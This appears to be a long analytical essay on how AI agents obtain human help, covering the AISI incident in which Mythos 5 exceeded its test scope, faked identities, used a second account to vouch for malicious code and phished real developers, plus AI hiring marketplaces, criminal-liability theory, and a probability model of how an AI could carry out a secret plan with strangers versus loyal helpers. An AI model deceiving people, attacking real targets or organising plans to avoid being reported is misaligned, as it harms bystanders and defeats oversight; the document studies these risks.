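In July 2026 an AI agent tried to gain trust by inventing people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

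Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs, but that is too few to show that they would never misbehave.

In the most serious case, the agent failed to solve the challenge by the intended route, then wrongly inferred that a public software project called myNetwork was connected to its target. The project is open source, so anyone can propose a change on GitHub, the website that hosts the code, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent opened an account under an invented name and proposed a fix with malicious code hidden in it.

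The first person to object was a bystander, whom SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. When Demir publicly warned the maintainer, the agent altered the code, claimed that the malicious part had got in by accident, and kept pressing for approval. It then used a second account to claim to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, which included a plan to wait a few minutes between the two messages so that the second would look independent.

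Demir didn't realise he was arguing with software, and the two accounts made him begin to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds. The agent also emailed developers under invented identities, without success.

The second account did roughly what a lieutenant does to reassure a nervous supplier, and it took the agent almost no effort. By the first section's test, the agent was acting alone, because the people who vouched for it didn't exist. But neither account could have been more than a few days old, and the sequence lasted only about a day and a half.

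Demir and the maintainer stopped the attack by judging the code, which didn't require them to spot an AI. The same code should have failed even if it had come from a respected human programmer. An agent with good code might therefore earn a maintainer's trust without pretending to be anyone.

Mythos 5 got further in a separate test that had no maintainer to persuade. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and security scanners installed it. Kumari explains in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that this exposed credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. The scanners presumably installed the package to inspect it, so this is weak evidence that the model had won anyone's trust.

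### What the test conditions explain

AISI's setup made the July incident more likely. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they didn't need to escape from anything to reach GitHub. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led them to believe that they couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. AISI says the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain their conduct, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

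Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Her argument seems right about the hacking but less convincing about the invented reviewer, because nobody had asked for one.

AISI's first report left open whether the agent knew that the people were real. Further analyses in October suggested that ignorance was a weaker excuse than it had seemed. When Anthropic replayed the incident from the transcript, Mythos 5 abandoned the attack unprompted once it was under way in only 2% of replays, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Explicit evidence that the developers were real raised that to just 5%. In Anthropic's experiments, a warning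 before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. AISI, however, found that telling the model in its notes that the target was a real person did not reduce the attack rate.

The model may also have been reasoning towards a convenient answer. When researchers asked several models whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave the most invalid justifications, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Every invalid justification they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

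Newer models did better, with Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and an internal research model starting the same attack in 0% to 13% of replays. This is encouraging, but it comes from one incident, and a model that attacks one time in ten is still a problem if thousands of copies are running.

AISI also said it intended to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident. In August the scope was still undecided, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. METR does not appear to have published the review by early December. Its 5 November report is about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

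### A video call in Hong Kong

Human criminals have shown that synthetic video can win enough trust for one transaction. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but the call reassured them, and the company lost about HK$200 million ($25 million) in 15 transfers.

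The criminals exploited the employee's existing trust in real colleagues rather than building their own, and they needed it only until the money had moved. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office. Keeping up the pretence for a year would have been much harder, because the real finance chief would eventually have heard someone mention the fake calls. Synthetic video has presumably improved since 2024, but more convincing video doesn't remove that difficulty.

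With an invented identity, there is no real person who might turn up and expose the fraud. Somebody used such an identity, Jia Tan, to contribute to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a hidden backdoor in the software. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, though most observers assume it was people rather than an AI. An invented person can evidently keep others' trust for years if all contact is in writing and most of the work is good.

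In the July incident, one AI agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. An invented person could therefore outlast the agent that created it and build up a longer history. The incident doesn't show that agents can do this, since they had only a few days. A request to meet or to pass an identity check could also expose the person as invented.

### Albania's AI minister

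Albania has openly given an AI official standing. Its government launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the country's online portal for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella a minister. It would oversee all public procurement and help make tendering "100% incorruptible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025).

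Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. Akin's law firm note *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* therefore describes the appointment of Diella, an AI, as symbolic. Diella's avatar replied in an address to parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*), but it does require ministers to be citizens.

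People still sign agreements for institutions. Jonaid Myzyri, the administrator of Albania's central purchasing body, signed its agreement for six months of technical support from the United Nations agency UNOPS. At the ceremony, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. That target is odd because an AI minister already oversees procurement.

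Diella's visible work is closer to a spokesperson's. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in November 2026 it presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in the new system. DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and said the government had given no details of how humans supervised it.

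Diella has one working credential, a digital seal. According to the Albanian government, 36,000 recently issued documents from the portal carried the seal by September 2025. A citizen who relies on one of those documents is trusting the Albanian state, which can presumably withdraw the seal at any time.

Political responsibility for Diella is clearer than legal responsibility. A presidential decree gave Rama direct responsibility, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister*. But Hazizaj, a critic, argued in a DW article that VoxNews reposted that current laws don't define who is legally responsible for the AI's actions.

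The actor Anila Bisha says she never consented to the use of her face and voice for Diella, the virtual minister. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that she sued the government rather than Diella.

Some observers fear that an AI minister could become a scapegoat. The Lowy Institute quotes a joke about unpopular decisions, "blame the bot". So far, Diella seems to have made few decisions that anyone could blame it for.

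The larger weakness is that an AI that relies on its sponsor's standing also inherits its sponsor's reputation. 24 Orë, citing the investigative journalism network OCCRP, reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and collaboration with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. An investigation doesn't prove that anyone rigged a tender, but Albanians who distrust the agency have little reason to trust its software, even though Rama says it is incorruptible.

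### When an invented person is enough

A fabricated human is most useful in brief written dealings, such as asking a supplier for a quotation, where the institution loses little by being wrong and won't need to find the person again. An agent can also try many times. If only one maintainer in a hundred would take an invented reviewer's word, an agent that approached 500 could expect about five successes. But failed attempts leave evidence and put other people on their guard. During AISI's tests, GitHub suspended one account after an agent used it for malicious projects, and the agent promptly appealed.

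In longer dealings, whether an AI can get by with an invented identity depends largely on whether the institution checks the work or the person. A software project can inspect each piece of code, so an invented contributor who does good work may last for years. A landlord can't check in advance that the rent will be paid, so he needs someone real to sue if the tenant misses a payment. Banks and licensing offices also need to be able to find someone later, and some will insist on seeing that person first. In these cases an AI needs a real human to vouch for it, or a company with real humans behind it.

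More institutions may start to insist on this. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects the recent incidents to raise questions about how organisations determine who authorised an agent and who is accountable for it. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that humans create agents and give them their tasks, "so people have to take responsibility for that". If GitHub had required a verified human behind every account, the agent would have found it much harder to invent its second reviewer.

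A human who vouches for an AI doesn't usually have to be devoted to it, unless the job involves lying for it. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease because it wanted to run an experiment, and Rama gave Diella a title for his own political reasons. Either could withdraw support at any time.

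## Hiring strangers for single tasks

Many errands don't require anyone to vouch for the AI. A person hired to collect a parcel needs to know where it is and whether they'll be paid, but may not care who wants it.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent connects through an API, which accepts requests from other programs, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models access to tools. The agent can then search the profiles, post a job, message applicants, book one of them and fund the payment by card or stablecoin, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*.

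The client describes the task, the place and the proof it wants. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the client can pick a worker or let an AI agent choose. The worker does the job and sends evidence, such as a photograph. Once the client approves the evidence, the site releases the money it has held in escrow.

Workers see the instructions and the price. Clients don't have to explain the purpose, though some do. For example, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces an agent's request for a stranger to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club.

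The site has also not reliably shown whether a client is a person. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 300 were labeled "human", including, by their count, every listing that came in through the API or MCP.

### Many profiles, little finished work

In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no count of completed jobs. A profile shows only that somebody signed up. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer describes signing up from Iran, mostly out of curiosity, and learning during registration that the site offered no jobs there.

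Demand was small from the start. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported more than 160,000 workers in the early days and only 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 workers for each agent. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* and other news reports mentioned more than 11,000 job ads, but that figure probably counts openings for workers, not separate listings. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, the homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties", the site's word for jobs. The 303 listings they collected had exactly 12,049 openings in total, because a single listing can ask hundreds of people to do the same thing, such as follow a social media account for $1.

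Workers had filled only 0.8% of those places, or about 96, according to the paper's table of results by channel. Elsewhere, Mehta and Deshkumar report 295 filled places (2.4%) and 50,953 applications, compared with 29,953 applications in the table. They also describe 14 on-site listings as 8.3% of the total, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6%. The table is safer to rely on because its columns add up, and the fill rate is low either way.

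An agent with one errand had a better than 0.8% chance of finding a worker, because listings with hundreds of places dominate that figure. About one listing in six showed at least one worker. Thirty-nine had an assigned worker, nine were partly full, and two of the 37 marked complete recorded a worker. None of these listings was much more than two weeks old.

A later count found many more cancellations. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, of which clients had already cancelled 531. All but one of the listings came from RentAHuman, and two rival sites were nearly empty. Of the 779 listings that advertised actual tasks, 48.5% involved physical action and 30.9% asked workers to prove their identity, although the workers had no reliable way to check the client's. YeckehZaare studied only the advertisements, so the count doesn't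 show how many jobs workers finished.

Some of the demand comes from ordinary companies. According to Y Combinator's profile *RentAHuman*, which includes the company's own launch text, the three-person company has used the site to collect data for AI and robotics firms and to experiment with an AI-managed laundromat.

### What a programmatic post proves

Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 listings (32.7%) to programmatic channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The other 204 came through the website.

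A programmatic post may reflect a human's decision to hire rather than an autonomous AI's. A person can write a short script that submits 20 job ads, with no AI involved, or dictate a listing to a chatbot that posts it through MCP. The count can also miss AI agents, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor.

Mehta and Deshkumar used the timing of posts to test whether software was making them. The median gap between posts was four minutes on the programmatic channels and nearly 34 minutes on the website. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. The timing is good evidence of automation but weak evidence that an AI was making decisions, since a simple loop in a script would produce the same pattern.

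Mehta and Deshkumar also found a client that told workers to send results to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. They treat this as a sign of a closed automated system. It looks more like an unfinished test, because a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the result to their own machine.

In the May data, 72 of the 779 listings were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and they were posted under only 20 client names. Three quarters of these listings involved physical action, compared with 44.7% of the listings labelled human. That would make sense if agents hire people mainly for physical tasks. But nobody verified the labels, and a few busy accounts could have produced the difference.

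### Six classes of abuse

The median price in the February listings was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about $1 million each. Two coders independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security, then sorted the relevant ones into six classes. Their agreement was 0.86 on relevance and 0.81 on class, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Class | What the client wanted | Listings | Median price per worker |
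|---|---|---|---|
| Credential fraud | New accounts on other companies' services, often in bulk | 8 | $13 |
| Identity impersonation | Someone to pose as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance | A fact about a place or person, checked by visit or phone | 12 | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | Follows and comments | 5 | $1 |
| Authentication circumvention | Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
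| Referral fraud | Sign-ups that earn somebody a bonus | 5 | $4 |

The two coders agreed closely, but their threshold for marking a listing as security-relevant may have been too low. Seven of the 12 reconnaissance listings asked workers to phone a public library, and the example Mehta and Deshkumar print is a question about opening hours. The coders also marked the Pepsi delivery as security-relevant. Another client wanted a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face, which is far more worrying.

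This sort of work existed long before AI agents could pay for it. Earlier research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace built for human clients, involved abuse such as opening fake accounts. The six classes cover about 12% of the RentAHuman listings.

Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules. Five each looked for signs of one kind of abuse: mass account creation, shared passwords, requests for login codes, impersonation and paid follows. The other two flagged clients who moved contact or payment off the site, and listings that offered many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), with one false positive.

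That result is probably too good, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same listings. They count 51 of the flagged listings as abuse, but their six classes contain only 35 listings. If only those 35 were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags, about a third, were wrong. Still, a moderator could check 52 listings in an afternoon, and Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that the site was moderating content.

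Each rule also checks only one listing at a time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that filters need to check combinations of harmless-looking steps. It also calls for measurements on other platforms before anyone generalises from RentAHuman.

### A crime divided into errands

Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that an agent could plan a crime, divide it into lawful errands, and hire a different stranger for each one. No worker would know enough to recognise the plan. A JURIST article describes a hypothetical case in which several workers each report one ordinary fact about a person's day, and only the agent and its user combine these facts.

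English law, which Krook mainly discusses, calls such a worker an "innocent agent", where "agent" means a person who acts for somebody else. Most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty mind. In an old case Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder although his wife had handed over the apple. She escaped conviction because she hadn't known about the poison.

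Responsibility therefore passes from the person who did the act to the person who planned it. Krook asks what happens when the planner is software, which can't have a guilty mind in law. He imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme through hired workers. The user never intended a crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the workers may not have understood what they were doing, so there might be nobody to convict.

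Innocent agency, in which someone carries out a crime without knowing it, is more plausible for a person who spends half an hour on one errand than for the workers in the pyramid scheme Krook describes. Those workers start a company and hold weekly meetings, so they would presumably notice the fraud.

Krook works through five scenarios, including a user who orders a crime, a user nobody can identify and a network of agents that instruct each other. In each, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of his 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on matters such as knowledge or negligence, and nine are no. Five of the noes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and a user who orders a crime is guilty whether or not the agent is, so the count doesn't mean that nine crimes in 20 would go unpunished.

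The serious gap arises when a lawful request leads unwitting workers to carry out a crime that nobody foresaw. None of the real incidents Krook describes fits that pattern.

A worker's criminal liability depends mostly on what they knew. To convict someone of helping with a crime, an English court needs proof that they knew the crime's essential facts. Krook adds that a worker who suspects something and avoids asking may count as wilfully ignorant, which can be enough for guilt. If the user has hidden their identity, the worker may be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

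Civil law leaves fewer gaps, if someone can find the operator. *AI is hiring* (Mixon 2026, in JURIST) asks who the employer is when an agent sends a worker to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle. The worker's contract could be with the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the marketplace. A company that authorised the agent to hire is the obvious candidate, much as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot. Whether the worker is legally an employee is harder to settle, though Mixon argues that very exact instructions make it more likely.

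### Krook's reforms

Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, because a user could open a new account and carry on with an identical copy. He would put more responsibility on people and companies.

Krook suggests holding users liable by adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous can be liable for harm without being at fault. He also proposes a new offence of deliberately bypassing an AI model's safeguards. He acknowledges that the first proposal wouldn't cover an agent that had never misbehaved before, and that the second could apply to researchers who break safeguards to test them.

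Developers would face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence, for risks to society as a whole. Krook compares this to the rules on chemical pollution. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and practices, as Australian law allows, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to identify one guilty manager. He concedes that strict liability may be difficult in practice, since people still find ways around safeguards after many years of research.

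Krook proposes that workers have a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, and strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. This is the least convincing part of his plan. A worker sees one errand and often can't tell that the client is an AI. Someone who earns $10 for a photograph can't investigate where it will go, so strict liability would mostly punish unlucky workers and deter honest ones. The marketplace can check far more, because it has the client's account, payments and other listings, but Krook doesn't single it out.

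### When the stranger doesn't turn up

Paid strangers are most useful for errands that end after one visit. Semafor describes how an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. Strangers can also observe places for a client, such as the one who offered $10 for geotagged photographs of a glacier. Hiring them to make phone calls is less useful, since agents can make many calls themselves, as Mona did when it interviewed baristas. A human caller may still help with people who hang up on machines.

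A stranger can also use their own legal identity for an agent, to a limited extent. Financial Express lists parcel pickups that require identification and documents that need a signature on paper. Showing their own passport is enough to collect a parcel, but not to take on a lease, because the worker's involvement ends with the task.

Even when the worker does the job, the agent may not know what happened. In March, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman chose one of about 70 candidates to release a lobster into the sea off Mexico for $270. Wilkins reports in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* that the agent couldn't view images, so its human handlers had to tell it that the worker's video didn't show the release. Models that can view images would do better. The worker complained that he hadn't been paid, while the handlers insisted they had sent the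 money.

Other jobs don't get done. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco that attracted 30 applicants but was still unfinished after two days. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days offering to work for $5 an hour and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He took a job putting up flyers, but the client changed the meeting point and then didn't have the flyers ready.

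Rogers also turned down an agent's offer of $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. He stopped replying once he realised the job was publicity for an AI startup. The agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and emailed him too, which he said gave him "the ick". Wilkins notes that the flyers also turned out to be for an AI advertising campaign.

Clients who don't pay may drive away reliable workers. In Mehta and Deshkumar's February study, one of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot. The client never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked complete recorded no worker. Some of those clients may have closed a test listing or hired someone elsewhere.

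No-shows become a bigger problem when a plan needs several people. Suppose an agent setting up a street stall needs five strangers to do one job each by noon. If each has an independent 80% chance of turning up, all five will turn up only about one time in three. Hiring two people for each job raises the chance that every job gets done to about 82%, but doubles the wage bill and the number of people who might wonder what the stall is for. Krook's criminal agent would have the same problem, and a curious worker would be a greater risk to it.

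Many workers will ask questions before they agree to anything. An honest employer can answer them, but an agent with something to hide has to invent a story and keep it consistent across conversations with different workers, who may meet and compare what they were told.

A worker who doesn't believe the client's story can go to the police. Someone who expects $25 for an afternoon has little reason to keep a client's secret, and may still have all the messages on their phone. There seems to be no published case of a RentAHuman worker reporting an AI client, but so few jobs have been finished that workers have had few chances to do so.

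## When a dedicated person is still needed

An agent that can't count on strangers to turn up or keep quiet might do better with one or two people devoted to it. Writers on AI risk disagree about how many people a capable AI would need, and they rarely say whether those people would have to be loyal.

### Two assistants, many strangers or nobody

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give one of the lowest estimates of how many people an AI would need, which is a couple of laboratory assistants, or robots instead. On the book's website, they add that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or by asking users.

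A lieutenant acts out of loyalty, so a laboratory worker who is bribed or tricked into helping an AI is not one. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right that two people would be enough, even if neither felt any loyalty to the AI.

The comparison between an AI on a computer and crime bosses who ran their empires from prison supports the need for lieutenants more than it seems meant to. A jailed boss sends orders to people who joined him before his arrest and who expect his friends outside to reward or punish them. A new AI would have no such organisation.

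In another reported case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. People will evidently go somewhere based on software output when going takes almost no effort, but a crowd is no help with a job that has to stay secret.

Krook argues that an agent that hires strangers gains all their physical abilities and their five senses. It could, for example, ask a worker whether some food smells bad before delivering it. He believes relatively simple agents can already do this without advanced robots.

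Others, including Understanding AI, expect robots to lag behind human workers for many years. If they are right, an AI would need an enormous human workforce, not just two assistants, to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running. But most of those workers would be doing ordinary jobs for wages and wouldn't have to be its followers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that involves no recruiting. The paper argues that AI can weaken the ways people keep control, such as voting and consumer choice, as it replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. No AI has to plot anything for this to happen. Operators could hand over the work piece by piece for their own reasons, much as Andon Labs handed over a shop.

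Much of this disagreement comes from people picturing different jobs. Running a mine takes many workers and no secrecy, while committing a crime in a laboratory might take only a few people but a lot of secrecy.

### What is hard to buy

Strangers who don't know a plan's purpose can't reveal it, as was the case with Aum's estate agent and geologist, but they are unsuitable for a job that would make the purpose obvious. Using a robot for such a job would avoid the risk of a worker telling someone, but the robot's owner or manufacturer could read its logs.

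It is also hard for an agent to get months of access by hiring people by the hour. A laboratory technician, for example, usually got the job through interviews and references, and keeps it by giving the employer no cause for alarm. An agent could bribe a technician instead of looking for a devotee, but a bribed insider can ask for more money later, or confess.

Plenty of people break the law for money, so legal risk alone doesn't create a need for loyalty. Loyalty matters more after an arrest. A hired smuggler has a strong reason to trade what they know for a shorter sentence, and an AI agent can't do much for someone in jail. A devoted helper may stick to the cover story, as two Aum members did in Australia.

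As models improve, agents should rely less on a helper's judgement when a plan fails. If a worker finds a door locked, the agent can decide what to do next from a photograph. It has to rely on the worker's judgement only when the two can't communicate, when a call would attract attention, or when the agent has misunderstood the place. Ordinary employees can correct such misunderstandings, as Mona's baristas did.

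Employees and contractors are enough for stocking a café or replacing a power supply, because such tasks involve few of these demands. A secret, illegal project lasting months inside a laboratory would involve all of them. Devoted helpers would therefore be unusually valuable in the example Yudkowsky and Soares chose, unless the AI could deceive its assistants about the project's purpose the whole time.

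### Ten strangers or two loyal helpers

Suppose an agent divides a plan into ten parts and hires a stranger for each. In this invented example, each stranger has a 90% chance of finishing and a 5% chance of reporting the client to someone who can stop the plan. The chance that all ten finish is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that none reports the client is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Multiplying the two shows that the risk of being reported lowers the plan's chance of success from about 35% to about 21%.

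Suppose two loyal helpers each do half of the plan, and each has a 95% chance of finishing and a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of success is 0.95² × 0.98², or about 87%.

The agent could improve its odds of success with strangers by hiring more people than it needs, or by replacing anyone who fails. Both methods reveal something about the plan to more people.

| Arrangement | People involved | All parts finished | Nobody reports | Both |
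|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stranger for each part | 10 | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Two strangers for each part | 20 | 90% | 36% | 32% |
| Three strangers for each part | 30 | 99% | 21% | 21% |
| One stranger for each part, replaced after a failure | About 11 | Nearly 100% | 57% | 57% |
| Two loyal helpers | 2 | 90% | 96% | 87% |

Hiring three people for each part doesn't improve the agent's chance of success, because the added risk that someone reports the plan cancels out the added reliability. Replacing only the people who fail works much better, if the agent has time. But even then the chance of success can't exceed 60%, because the plan still involves at least ten people who might report it.

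This assumes that each person's success and silence are independent of everything else, which is unlikely. A storm could keep every stranger at home on the same day. If all ten heard the same convincing story, they might all believe it or all see through it, and the chance that nobody reports could then be as high as 95%. The two loyal helpers might be friends who both fall out with the AI at the same time.

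The comparison also favors the loyal pair, who each do five times as much work as a stranger. If their 95% applied to each of the ten parts instead of each helper's half of the plan, their chance of success would fall to about 58%, almost the same as for strangers with replacements. The agent also has to find these helpers first. If it had an even chance of finding two suitable people, the 87% would fall to 43%.

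The chance that a stranger reports the plan matters most. If it fell from 5% to about 1.3% per stranger, an agent using strangers and replacing them as needed would do as well as one using the loyal pair. When a plan is harmless, there is nothing to report, and an agent that keeps replacing people will nearly always get it done. An agent benefits from loyal people mainly when a stranger who understood the plan would want to stop it.

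### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a loaded crossbow, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. For the previous three weeks he had been talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika.

Chail did not get the idea of killing the Queen from the chatbot. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had already thought of it earlier in 2021. Chail said his main motive was revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for police and military jobs, partly to get close to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He didn't join Replika until 2 December.

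Sarai did encourage him. When Chail wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, the chatbot replied "that's very wise", according to RTÉ. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, and in the same conversation agreed that they would be united in death. These replies look more like the output of software that was affectionate and agreeable whatever the user wrote than like the pursuit of a goal.

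One of the replies may have prevented a killing. Chail told police that, inside the grounds, he remembered Sarai's remark about living and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

Dr Brown, the psychiatrist treating Chail, considered him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, a psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot's replies might have reinforced his intentions. Krook writes that the judge, Hilliard, found the chatbot's words to be part of the reason for the crime, but Hilliard recorded the psychiatrists' opinions without making that finding. He found that Chail was psychotic by the time he entered the castle grounds, but had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Chail pleaded guilty and received nine years' custody,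 to begin in a secure hospital.

By the definition used here, Chail was not Sarai's lieutenant. He was carrying out his own plan and had told the chatbot about it.

### A lawyer for LaMDA

Blake Lemoine had much better access than Chail. As a Google engineer, he tested LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, and came to believe it was sentient. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that Lemoine objected when Wired wrote that he had hired a lawyer for LaMDA. He said that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer, that he invited one to his house, and that after a conversation LaMDA "chose to retain his services".

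If that is accurate, the idea came from the software and a human acted on it. But the evidence for the request is Lemoine's own account, and in his published interview he suggests answers. Dazed's *Blake Lemoine on the ethical implications* quotes him telling LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asking whether that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." Agreeing with a leading question doesn't show that a model wants anything, and one request for a lawyer is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

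LaMDA gained very little from the lawyer. Lemoine told Wired that Google sent a cease and desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, but Google denied sending one. Lemoine later said the lawyer backed off because threats from major law firms had made him worry about being disbarred. LaMDA couldn't legally hire anyone, so it isn't clear who would have paid the lawyer or whose instructions he could have followed.

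Lemoine also lost his position. Lodewick writes that Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, while *LaMDA Comes Alive?* attributes the leave to breaches of confidentiality, including his hiring of the lawyer. Either way, he had been useful to LaMDA because he had access to it through his job at Google, and he lost that access by speaking up for it.

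### The missions alleged in Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. In March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini played a part in his death. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists no answer from Google as of April, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims since. The following account of the missions is therefore allegation, except where it comes from reporters who read the chats.

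According to the lawsuit, as reported in O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (2026), Gavalas talked aloud with Gemini and treated it as his wife. He became convinced that the chatbot was a conscious being, held captive in a warehouse close to the Miami airport. In late September he went there armed, looking for a humanoid robot and a truck to intercept. HNGN's *Florida Father Sues Google* (2026) adds that he drove for more than 90 minutes and that he was instructed to stage an accident that would destroy the truck and leave no witnesses.

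No truck came. Gemini allegedly told him it had called off the mission because of government surveillance, then gave him new objectives over the following days. The complaint also alleges that Gemini later encouraged him to end his life.

Google replied that Gemini made clear it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. That may be true without contradicting much of the complaint. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* says chat transcripts reviewed by The Wall Street Journal show Gemini reminding him several times that it was an AI engaged in role play, then resuming the scenarios. The chats ran to 2,000 printed pages, according to To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, so both sides can find passages that help them.

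Unlike Chail, Gavalas had no known violent plan before he began using the chatbot. He first used it for shopping, travel and help with writing. If the complaint is accurate, Gemini proposed the mission and he set out to complete it. That would make his case the strongest evidence of these that a person will take serious risks in the physical world on a chatbot's instructions.

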